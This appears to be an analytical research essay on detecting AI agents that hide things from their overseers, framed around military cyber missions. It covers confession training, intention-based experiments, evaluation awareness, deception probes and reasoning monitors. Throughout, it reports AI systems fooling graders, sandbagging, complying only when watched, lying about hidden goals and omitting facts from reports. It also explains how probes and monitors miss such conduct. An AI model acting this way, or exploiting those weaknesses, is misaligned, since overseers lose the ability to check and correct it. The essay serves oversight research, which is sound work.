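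In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be 8.8% if the model broke them in half of the cases and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect the method to work. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. Once the model has cheated, it can easily show how it did so, while a false denial might fool the grader only half the time. An honest confession therefore has the higher expected reward as long as the grader accepts such confessions more than half the time.

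OpenAI tested this by training a model's main answers and its confessions against a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers by labeling sentences with false word counts. Over the same training, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* includes a reply doubting that this will last. An honest admission is easy to verify, but a false "this is fine" is as hard to check as the original work, so the argument is weaker for an AI system that can predict which lies will succeed. This seems right to me as far as it goes, and it is another reason to keep independent records, so that the grader can check a denial against them.

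The confessions can also leave out the model's motive. Barak and colleagues tested models that had a reason to underperform, because a score above 50% would stop their deployment. After the training, the model often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. A military overseer who got such a confession would learn what the agent hid but not whom it was hiding it from. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might confess honestly to what its overseers ask about but leave out what they did not think to ask.

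OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and attributes most of the missed confessions to genuine confusion. The method depends on never penalizing a model for what it admits. If Task Force Lexington retrained its agents to stop conduct it knew about only from their confessions, it might teach them to stop confessing.

### Confessing to the wrong person

A military agent has to keep secrets from anyone who captures it, and training it to confess could make that harder. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each one, the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it tasks with a second goal, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider, and ordered it to keep that goal secret.

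The original model always denied having a hidden goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it and revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. False admissions occurred in at most 1% of cases. The trained model remained just as able to carry out the hidden goal. Li and colleagues got the most information from it by asking a multiple-choice question before open ones, because opening with "What is your secret objective?" led to more denials.

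But the trained model was disobeying an order to keep a secret, and an agent in an enemy network also has such orders. In a separate test where a user's instructions conflicted with the system instructions, the training reduced how often the model followed the system instructions from 72% to 61%. An adversary who captured an agent trained this way might be able to question it as successfully as its overseers could.

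The command could avoid this by keeping the confessing part at home. Li and colleagues also tested a setup in which the original model did the tasks and a trained copy answered questions about the transcripts. The copy detected hidden goals slightly less well, recovered fewer details, and was easier to mislead with a decoy, an innocent second goal that the model could admit to instead. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights that stays switched off while the model works. Either way, the overseers would need a transcript of the mission, which an agent ordered to report as little as possible may never send.

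### Who may ask

An agent may also have a legitimate reason not to answer, for example if the inspector is not cleared to know the cover identity. The agent should then decline openly, without denying that it used a cover, and name someone who is cleared to hear the answer. It should also confirm who is asking before it says anything, because an enemy could pose as an inspector.

Dividing the agent's account among several people also creates gaps. Suppose one officer is cleared to hear about the adversary's network and another about the cover identity. The agent uses its cover to enter a civilian firm's network on the way to the target and tells neither officer. Each could reasonably assume that the other had been told.

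To prevent this, the agent can submit one complete list to a protected archive, which releases each entry only to people with clearance for it. Everyone else sees that the entry exists and who can read it. If the list has 40 entries and an inspector can read 31, she knows there are nine more and whom to ask about them. An outside checker with clearance for all 40 should compare the list with the independent records.

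## Varying the sensors to see what the concealment responds to

Overseers can also investigate whom an agent is hiding from, without relying on its answers, by changing who can watch it. An agent that removes its traces so that enemy investigators won't find them has no reason to do so once it learns that nobody will investigate. If it leaves entries out of a log to hide information from its operator, it has no reason to continue when the operator cannot see the log.

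### What it means to intend an outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build a definition of intention on this idea. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action also certain to bring the outcome about. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if he could get the money without it. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if something else were about to destroy the car.

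An agent that removes its traces from an enemy computer may similarly know that its own side's inspectors will lose evidence, without removing them for that reason. In symbols, the agent intends the outcomes Y if:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as under π]

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), π′ is an alternative policy, and U measures how much the agent values the result. E is the average over everything that might happen. Y must contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes side effects like Alice's car. The full definition also allows an agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances but not others.

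*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates intention and deception with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and the enemy does not know which. The defender holds its ground or retreats, and the enemy then decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points if it avoids an attack, and another point if it holds when strong or retreats when weak.

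If the defender always holds, the enemy never attacks, and the defender averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points. An honest defender would retreat when weak, be attacked, and average 2.8. But if the enemy were certain not to attack, the honest policy would average 3. That is more than 2.9, so when the defender holds while weak, it intends to prevent an attack.

Sahbane and colleagues take their definition of deception from earlier work by Ward and others. An agent S deceives a target T about a claim φ if:

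S intends to cause T's decision ∧ T believes φ ∧ φ is false ∧ S does not believe φ

The symbol ∧ means "and". Belief is also defined by behavior. T believes φ if it acts as it would if it had seen that φ was true, and would act differently if it had seen that φ was false. In the war game, the weak defender deceives the enemy about its strength.

An overseer can apply this definition to different targets of deception. In the logistics mission, the cover identity deceives the adversary with the commander's approval. When the final report leaves out the civilian firm, the commander falsely believes the agent touched only the adversary's network, so does not warn the firm. Whether the agent deceived the commander depends on whether it left the firm out in order to influence what the commander would do.

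### Inferring intention from behavior

Overseers cannot look up what an agent values, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that relies only on behavior:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed)

If an agent changes its policy when an outcome is guaranteed whatever it does, it intended that outcome. For example, earlier researchers trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it had not been running there to get the coin.

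The intended outcome of concealment is an observer's ignorance, which experimenters can guarantee by removing the observer's sensors. The agent also has to know that the sensors are gone, because intention depends on what the agent believes. If it thinks the enemy is still listening, it will keep hiding even after the experimenters remove the enemy's sensors.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral version agrees with the original for an agent that always finds the best policy after any change, and switches policy only if it gains by doing so. Language models at best come close to this. The researchers also found a case in which the behavioral test seemed to fail. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The more plausible explanation is that the added sentence named the explosive and made the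 model notice what it was translating. A naive reading of the test would instead imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

Telling an agent that nobody is watching could likewise change more than what it believes about the sensors. Experimenters can limit this by keeping the wording of the conditions as similar as possible. In one test, OpenAI told a model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in a matched version told it that scoring below the threshold would. During training, the model reasoned more and more about being tested, but only in the version that gave it a reason to do badly.

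### Four conditions on a range

Overseers could run the experiment on a cyber range, a closed network where units practice attack and defense. They would set up a copy of the adversary's logistics network and send the agent in many times, wiping its memory between runs. They would assign each run at random to one of four conditions, which combine two choices:

- Adversary sensors are present or absent. When they are present, the adversary records traffic and examines its computers. When they are absent, the agent's intelligence briefing tells it so.
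- Overseer monitoring is present or absent. When it is present, the operator reads the server log and inspectors recover the computers. When it is absent, the agent learns that nobody on its own side will do either.

The experimenters still have to record what the agent does in every condition, store the recordings where the agent cannot reach them, and keep them from the operator. Someone who does not know which condition each run belonged to then counts how often the agent hid something on each channel: the adversary's host, the encrypted link, the server log and the final report.

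In a simple model, hiding takes the agent 2 points of effort, and the agent hides only if keeping an observer ignorant is worth more than that.

| Why the agent hides | Both can see | Only the adversary can see | Only the overseer can see | Neither can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's ignorance is worth 5 points | Hides | Hides | Does not hide | Does not hide |
| Overseer's ignorance is worth 5 points | Hides | Does not hide | Hides | Does not hide |
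| Each is worth 5 points | Hides | Hides | Hides | Does not hide |
| Each is worth 1.5 points | Hides | Does not hide | Does not hide | Does not hide |
| Fixed habit | Hides | Hides | Hides | Hides |

Concealment is mission-directed if the agent values only the adversary's ignorance, and monitor-directed if it values only the overseer's. The experiment can therefore distinguish two agents that remove the same traces from the same computer, which can't be done just by identifying who lost information.

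The third row shows why the experiment needs all four conditions. An agent with two sufficient reasons to hide will keep hiding when either observer is gone, so experimenters who removed one observer at a time would see no change and might mistake the hiding for a habit.

A fixed habit produces roughly the same rate of hiding in every condition. An agent might acquire one if it removed its traces at the end of every training mission. It would then remove them even from a computer nobody could ever examine, and under Ward and colleagues' definition it would not intend to keep anyone ignorant by doing so. The inspectors would still lose the evidence, so the command would have a reason to retrain the agent but not to treat it as disloyal.

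Real agents will not follow the table exactly. An agent might remove its traces in 80% of runs when the adversary can investigate and in 10% when it can't, regardless of what its own side can see. It might also thin the server log in 10% of runs when the operator can read it and in 5% when the operator can't, regardless of what the adversary can see. The trace removal would be largely mission-directed, while the log thinning would be a weak sign of monitor-directed concealment.

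### When monitoring changes behavior for other reasons

An agent may behave better when it is monitored, and so have less to hide. If it broke into the civilian firm in 30% of unmonitored runs and 5% of monitored ones, the number of incomplete reports could fall under monitoring even if it concealed every break-in. To avoid this, experimenters could start every run just after the agent has entered the firm's network, so that its remaining choice is whether to report the break-in.

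Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, ran roughly half of the four-condition experiment, varying only the overseer's monitoring. They trained an openly available model, Kimi K2.6, to care about helping as many people as possible and to understand how oversight works. They then rewarded it for following company rules that made it less helpful. In one setting, it had to push a paid plan on customers who needed only the free one. A file in its workspace showed whether the session was monitored.

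The researchers measured the oversight flip, which is the rate of compliance in monitored sessions minus the rate in unmonitored ones. It averaged between 1 and 18 percentage points in the three settings before the reward training, and between 43 and 95 points afterwards. Every session in that training was monitored, so a model that complied only when watched earned the same reward as one that always complied. Task Force Lexington's agents could learn the same pattern if they train only under supervision, and their overseers could not detect it without an unmonitored condition.

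But a response to monitoring does not prove that an agent is evading its overseers. The researchers also tested a control model that had not received the implanted values. Before the reward training, it followed the sales rule in 47.3% of monitored sessions and 12.1% of unmonitored ones, a difference of 35 points. Another AI model judged that the control model was simply following company policy in three-quarters of the monitored cases where it complied. The sign of monitoring may have reminded it of the policy. A military experiment should therefore give the agent the same reminder of its reporting duties in all four conditions.

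The results may also depend on what the agent is hiding. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which ten models had to follow a rule that went against a value such as sympathy. Their compliance was about 5 to 50 percentage points higher when the researchers told them that somebody might be monitoring. About a quarter of the variation in these gaps depended on which model was paired with which value. An agent that reports its technical failures whether or not anyone is watching might still hide harm to civilians only when an overseer is watching.

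### How many runs it takes

The number of runs needed in each condition to tell two rates, p₁ and p₂, apart is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For rates of 5% and 10%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per condition |
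|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 20 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Four conditions with 430 runs each make 1,720 runs. If each run took two hours and the command had 20 copies of the range, the experiment would take about a week. That is feasible for a new agent, but the command would have to repeat the experiment whenever it retrained the agent in a way that might change the results.

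The number of runs needed depends on the question. If the adversary's sensors had no effect on how often the agent thinned the server log, the experimenters could combine the conditions in pairs and use half as many runs. If the agent thinned the log in 10% of runs when both sides could see and 5% in every other condition, they would need about 730 runs per condition to detect that combined effect. Testing four channels produces extra false alarms, and allowing for them would raise the 430 runs to about 610.

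The experiment is impractical for rare concealment. At rates like those Anthropic found in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishing a rate of one case per 100,000 runs from a rate of two would take more than two million runs per condition. The experiment is better suited to routine concealment, such as trace removal, which overseers already see often and need to explain.

### Substitutes on real missions

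Commanders cannot run the experiment properly on a live operation. They do not control the enemy's sensors, and telling an agent inside an enemy network that its own side has stopped watching could cause the misconduct they want to prevent. Real missions also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the sensors. A network with good sensors probably contains more valuable systems, so an agent that hid more there might be responding to the value of the target.

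Overseers can instead look for changes that happen by accident. Suppose the operator's log viewer fails for 50 sessions and the agent knows about it. If the agent normally thins its log in 10% of sessions and the failure makes no difference, it should do so in about five of the 50. Two or fewer would occur by chance 11% of the time, so finding only two would be weak evidence that the agent responded to the missing observer. Overseers can also compare the agent with another whose log viewer kept working. If both thinned their logs less during that period, the failed viewer probably wasn't the reason.

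A command could also replay recorded missions in simulation, changing only what the agent learns about the sensors. AI developers already run large simulations. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool, and found that Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. Replaying missions avoids the danger of removing oversight from a live agent, but the agent may notice that the simulated network's responses are not quite right.

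### An agent that recognizes the test

If an agent realizes that the network is a copy, it may do what it thinks the experimenters want. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and developers have found a good deal of it. A study of covert actions that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025 found that the model o3 wrote more about being tested over the course of training meant to improve its abilities. The share of alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote for OpenAI in March 2026.

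Anthropic's recent figures are higher, though they measure something different. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, quotes them from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from automated audits, a judge found internal evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, the card gives little indication of how the model's behavior changed, or by how much. For an earlier model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the effects on behavior appeared modest.

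Models can behave worse in a test than in real use, the opposite of what people usually fear, and the direction of the change matters for the experiment. An OpenAI study published on 3 November compared how well six models obeyed warnings in a test and in similar real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. They wrote about being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about obeying warnings, but 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test and real cases were only roughly matched. Still, a military agent might hide more on the range than on a mission if it thought the range was a test of stealth, and less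 if it thought the range was a test of honesty.

Suppose the agent stops hiding from its overseers whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognized 40% of runs in every condition, concealment rates of 10% and 5% would fall to 6% and 3%, and the experimenters would need about 750 runs per condition instead of 430 to detect the difference. If it recognized 80%, they would need about 2,300. An agent that recognized every run would show no concealment from its overseers. A clear response to overseer monitoring is therefore better evidence than the absence of one, provided that the agent was equally likely to recognize the test in each condition. If being told that nobody was watching made the agent suspect a test, that alone could produce a difference between conditions.

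One reply is to make the range more realistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accepts that tests have to become more realistic as models improve. But Infobae reports that a setting that convinced one generation of models may not convince the next, and that models can detect inconsistent tool responses even in simulations based on real conversations. Testers would therefore need to recheck the range for each new generation of agents.

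Researchers can also try to suppress the model's internal recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Some misbehavior increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, while other test results changed little. This suggests the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. However, the method reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced its unwritten awareness. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research gave evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the same model's alignment.

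Awareness of being tested may affect some models more than others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence. One group found that written awareness had little effect on the benchmark behavior of openly available reasoning models, while another found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed the rate of covert actions in the Apollo and OpenAI study.

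Experimenters can check this for their own agent by telling it in some runs that it is being tested. Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), tried this on two Claude models in a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task. Overseers could put more trust in a military agent's behavior on the range if it responded like Fable 5.1. If it responded like Fable 5.2, they could not take good behavior there as evidence that it would report the civilian firm on a real mission.

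## Reading the model's reasoning and internal activity

An agent may recognize a test and adjust its behavior, so overseers have a reason to look at its chain of thought and internal activity. Either can show that the model knows it is saying something false, but it is much harder to tell from them whom the model means to deceive.

### How researchers train a deception probe

A language model represents each piece of text it handles, called a token, as a long list of numbers and recalculates the list in each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. Many deception probes build on the linear probes that Apollo Research published in early 2025. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, followed Apollo's method:

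1. They took true facts and had models present each one honestly in one example and dishonestly in another.
2. They recorded the model's activity at the tokens that stated the fact.
3. They fitted a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the honest examples from the dishonest ones.
4. They scored each new response by averaging over its tokens.

score = average of (w · h + b)

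Here h is the list of numbers for one token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A high score means the activity resembles the dishonest examples, and a score above a threshold raises a flag.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that Apollo's probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception they had not been trained on. AUROC is a measure of ranking on which guessing scores 0.5. One of Apollo's tests used a simulated trader that hid its insider trading from its manager.

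A probe can rank responses well and still miss most deception at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday office tasks with some source of pressure, such as a corrupted file or an order that conflicted with the user's request, and checked the agents' reports against records of what they had done. They then replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini models through a smaller open model and trained probes on that model's activity. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive transcripts. It caught 21 when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and all 37 at 5%.

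### Probes on deliberately wrong answers

Panfilov and colleagues used their probes to study models that pretended to help with harmful requests. Instead of refusing, some models gave instructions that sounded dangerous but did not work. Every automated judge they tested on the text alone mistook some of these answers for real ones.

To check the probes, the researchers needed answers they knew were deliberately wrong. They used pairs of math problems with the same structure, one on a harmless topic and one on a harmful topic. They first found the harmless problems a model could solve, then gave it the harmful versions with an instruction to deceive. If the model got one of these wrong, the mistake was probably intentional.

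The researchers measured the probe's performance by its F1 score, which combines the share of deceptions caught with the share of flags that are correct (100% is perfect). The probe scored 96% on one model with 32 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), 73% and 80% on two others of that size, and only 8% on a model with 4 billion. In a separate test on the three larger models, the probes flagged more than 99% of faked harmful answers and fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary requests.

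The researchers also shifted one model's internal activity along the probe's direction as the model worked. Shifting it one way cut deliberately wrong answers to 5%, and shifting it the other way raised them to 96%, so the direction probably corresponds to something the model uses when it deceives.

The model in this study deceived a malicious user, which is roughly what its developer would want. That resembles an agent deceiving the enemy under orders more than it resembles an agent deceiving its commander. For military overseers, the study is therefore good evidence both that a probe can detect deception and that approved deception will set it off.

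### Whether role-play counts

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind question whether researchers have suitable examples to test such probes on. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs does this, and needs some idea of what the other players believe. No such idea is needed by a stick insect, which misleads predators without trying to, or by a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it outside before.

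Many tests ask a model to play a character who has a reason to lie. In one, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents after a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely told him it was, but also described its own posture and facial expression, as in a novel. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to fool anyone. When they asked several models whether such instructions were likely in real use, most rated them much less plausible than instructions from real applications.

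The same doubt applies to the insider-trading test, in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that lying to a fictional manager does not show that the model intends to deceive a real one.

Whether an agent was role-playing or meant to mislead headquarters matters when the operator decides what to do next. An agent that lapsed into its cover identity while writing to headquarters may need clearer instructions, while one that meant to mislead should lose its freedom to operate. The distinction matters less for the immediate harm, because if a role-playing agent leaves the civilian firm out of its report, the commander still doesn't know to warn the firm. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts a false statement as a lie even when it fits the character the model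 is playing.

A cover story creates a further problem if the agent believes it. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed what the model believed about itself. If a cover story convinced an agent that it was a maintenance contractor, the agent could tell its own side the same thing without lying, and a probe for lies might not detect the falsehood.

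Smith and colleagues recommend testing whether a deception is strategic by changing what the model believes and seeing whether its behavior changes. This requires experiments like the one on the cyber range, because a single transcript is seldom enough evidence.

### Lying to a rival and helping a friend

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, comes closer to comparing targets. He told two small models to win a game by making the user believe something false, and let them invent their own lies. In the control condition, he told them to help a teammate with the same question. He kept only the facts that a model knew and lied about, which left 24 of 35 for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 of 35 for Phi-3-mini.

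Instead of training a probe for this test, Nyoma calculated the residual rank of the model's activity. This measures how much of the activity remains after removing its eight strongest patterns:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σ's are the strengths of the patterns, from largest to smallest. Every lie had a higher residual rank than the truthful answer to the same question. The lies were just as easy to detect when the models were told to make them sound natural.

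The samples are small. A method that was right only 88% of the time would still get all 24 facts right in about one experiment in 20, and a method that was right 76% of the time would get all 11 facts right about as often. More importantly for an overseer, the model always lied to the opponent and told the truth to the teammate, so the measurement could have picked up the lying, the competitive instructions or both. It also cannot show what a lie to a teammate would look like.

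Jayabahu's experiment has the same gap. A model learns a secret value, either 0 or 1, and should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. In one version, he rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this way until it lied in every trial with the rival. It almost never lied to the ally.

He then trained one probe to read the secret value from ally trials alone. In those trials, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. In rival trials they are always opposites, which means that:

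AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

The probe's AUROC for the truth in rival trials averaged 0.006, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, but it had about twice as many examples, and it may have been detecting a stored copy of the secret value, which appeared in the model's instructions. Still, a command that trained a probe only on honest reports to headquarters could likewise think the probe was detecting what the agent believed when it was detecting what the agent's orders required.

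Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained a model to behave differently toward two groups of customers. It steered enterprise customers toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so, but behaved normally toward customers on a free plan. A probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The probe flagged only 2% of the same denials to free customers. The researchers suggest that when the model talks to a free customer, it may in some sense not believe it has the goal of steering customers toward Bird Labs.

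The probe distinguished a lie from a sincere denial when the words were the same, but none of these experiments compares lying to an enemy with lying to an overseer. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies deception by whether the audience is a developer, an evaluator or a user, but this classification does not show that a probe can tell the audiences apart.

A useful experiment would include lies to the enemy, lies to the commander, lies to both and honest reports to both, all in nearly identical wording. A probe might still detect only whose name was in the instructions. A harder test would use an action that isn't addressed to anyone, such as removing traces from a computer that both enemy investigators and friendly inspectors might examine.

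### What a flag is worth when some deception is approved

Suppose a probe detects 95% of deceptive turns and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. The table compares two agents that each take 10,000 turns and deceive their overseer in 10 of them. The first agent practices no other deception, while the second also deceives the enemy, with approval, in 3,000 turns.

| | No approved deception | 3,000 turns of approved deception |
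|---|---|---|
| Flags on turns that deceive the overseer | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Flags on approved deception | 0 | 2,850 |
| Flags on honest turns | 99.9 | 69.9 |
| Share of flags that concern the overseer | 9% | 0.3% |
| Review time at ten minutes per flag | 18 hours | 488 hours |

The probe detects deception equally well in both columns. Approved deception overwhelms reviewers with correct but irrelevant flags, and lowers a flag's likelihood ratio for deceiving the overseer from 95 to about 3.

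The figure of 95% is optimistic for many probes. If the probe caught only 19% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, as Zhang and colleagues' did, only about 2% of the flags would concern the overseer even without any approved deception. (The comparison is rough, because they counted detections by transcript and false alarms by turn.)

The calculation is also right only if the probe is equally sensitive to both kinds of deception, which it may not be. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors separated instructed deception from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.72 when the model had not been told to deceive. Deception of the enemy is usually instructed, unlike most deception of the commander. If the probe caught 95% of approved deceptions but only 20% of unapproved ones, two of about 2,900 flags would concern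 deception of the commander.

Other probes might make the opposite error. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes and found that many reacted strongly to whether a model was following instructions. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe that tracked obedience instead of honesty would score "[11]" as more honest. On a military mission, such a probe would tend to miss a lie that somebody on the staff had ordered the agent to tell an inspector, though it might correctly ignore approved cover and flag an unauthorized omission.

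### Asking about the overseer

Overseers can avoid many irrelevant flags by running the probe only on messages addressed to them. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 turns are reports to the command server, including all 10 that deceive the overseer. The probe would raise 9.5 real flags and 4.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of the flags would be real.

This works only if deception elsewhere in the mission does not affect how the probe scores an honest report. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found evidence that it might. He told models to give false answers, but in 29% to 41% of cases they gave the correct answer anyway. His probes scored those correct answers as deceptive just as reliably as the lies, so they seem to have detected the instruction to deceive. An agent with a cover plan is under such an instruction for the whole mission. If that raised the false-alarm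 rate on honest reports to 50%, only 4% of the flags would be correct.

Kumar's probes also transferred poorly. On the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions scored 0.147 on statements that contradicted the model's beliefs, far worse than guessing. Training on more varied writing styles made the probes much more robust to changes in style, but Kumar did not show that this would help with a new kind of deception.

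Hollinsworth and colleagues addressed the lack of variety by assembling 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. They tested probes trained on these transcripts on agents that had a normal task and secret instructions to do something else. After each step they inserted a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% in one set of tests and 98.0% in another. AI monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning reached 97.7% and 97.6%, and cost far more to run.

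A military version could name the overseer in the question, for example "Did you hide anything from your operator?" An agent that had deceived only the enemy could truthfully answer no. If the probe scored only that answer, approved deception would no longer produce thousands of flags. This seems the most promising way to make a probe distinguish whom the agent deceived, though Hollinsworth and colleagues tested questions about the user's wishes, not about which of two parties an agent had deceived. Their less specific questions also produced false positives in long sessions.

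Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probes to detect statements the model believes are false, not ones that are true but misleading. In the logistics mission, the final report could leave out the civilian firm even if every sentence in it were true. A direct question about other networks would force the agent either to mention the firm or to say something false, and the probe could then score the answer.

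An agent may also believe that its answer is true. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that probes can miss a model that has come to regard its hostile conduct as justified. They might also miss an agent that had persuaded itself that operational security required it to withhold information from its operator.

### What a stated reason can show

A chain of thought can show whom the agent means to deceive. Suppose the logistics agent writes that the operator would stop the mission if she learned about the civilian firm, so the report should omit the firm. This reasoning is strong evidence of monitor-directed concealment because it has nothing to do with the enemy. Smith and colleagues consider such transcripts generally unambiguous, although a model playing a character can still be an exception.

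A monitor that only searched for phrases like "avoid detection" would be of little use, since a military agent may write them on every mission. The monitor has to identify whom the agent is hiding from. Suppose an agent deceives its overseer in 10 of 10,000 turns and mentions the overseer in its reasoning in 6 of those 10. If the monitor catches those 6 and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other turns, it would raise about 16 flags, 6 of them correct, however often the agent deceived the enemy. If the agent mentioned the overseer in only one of the 10 turns, about 1 flag in 11 would be correct and the monitor would miss the other nine deceptions.

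A stated military reason for an action is weaker evidence. If the agent writes that investigators may search the computer and then removes its traces, the statement may be sincere but leave out a second motive, such as destroying evidence of the break-in at the civilian firm. The model may also write a reason that had little effect on what it did, or conceal something without writing about it, as early versions of Claude Mythos Preview apparently did.

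Written reasoning is still useful for now because it is hard for models to carry out complicated plans without it. In Panfilov and colleagues' math tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 read other models' reasoning and detected deliberately wrong answers about as well as the probes did, with an average F1 score of 47% across eight models, compared with 49% for the probes. Both did much better on the larger models. The researchers think GPT-5 did well because the models often wrote down their intention to deceive.

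That advantage may not last. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Models can also do more without writing their reasoning down. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe several cases where developers accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought during training. If a grader penalizes a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about its intention. Smith and colleagues add that future models might encode their reasoning or stop reasoning in ordinary language.

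As with confessions, Task Force Lexington could create this problem itself if it used its agents' private reasoning to decide which agents to correct. It could reduce the risk by reading the reasoning to find problems without showing it to whatever grades the agents in training.

Probes might not make up for the loss. Panfilov and colleagues found that their probes stopped giving a meaningful signal on models whose written reasoning did not reflect how they reached their answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues got good results without the reasoning, so the outcome probably depends on the model and the probe.

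### Agents that send nothing back

All of these methods need a record from the agent. In the largest model Kumar tested, the activity for one token at one layer is 5,376 numbers, or about 11 kilobytes at two bytes each. That is six times the size of the compact list of 200 contacted systems that an agent might send home, and a session contains thousands of tokens.

If overseers can recover a complete transcript, including the reasoning, they don't need to transmit the internal activity. They can recreate it at home by running the text through a copy of the same model. Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts through a different model. This is easier when the original is unavailable, but it shows how the second model processes the text, not what happened inside the first. With either method, a transcript the agent has edited would mislead the probe.

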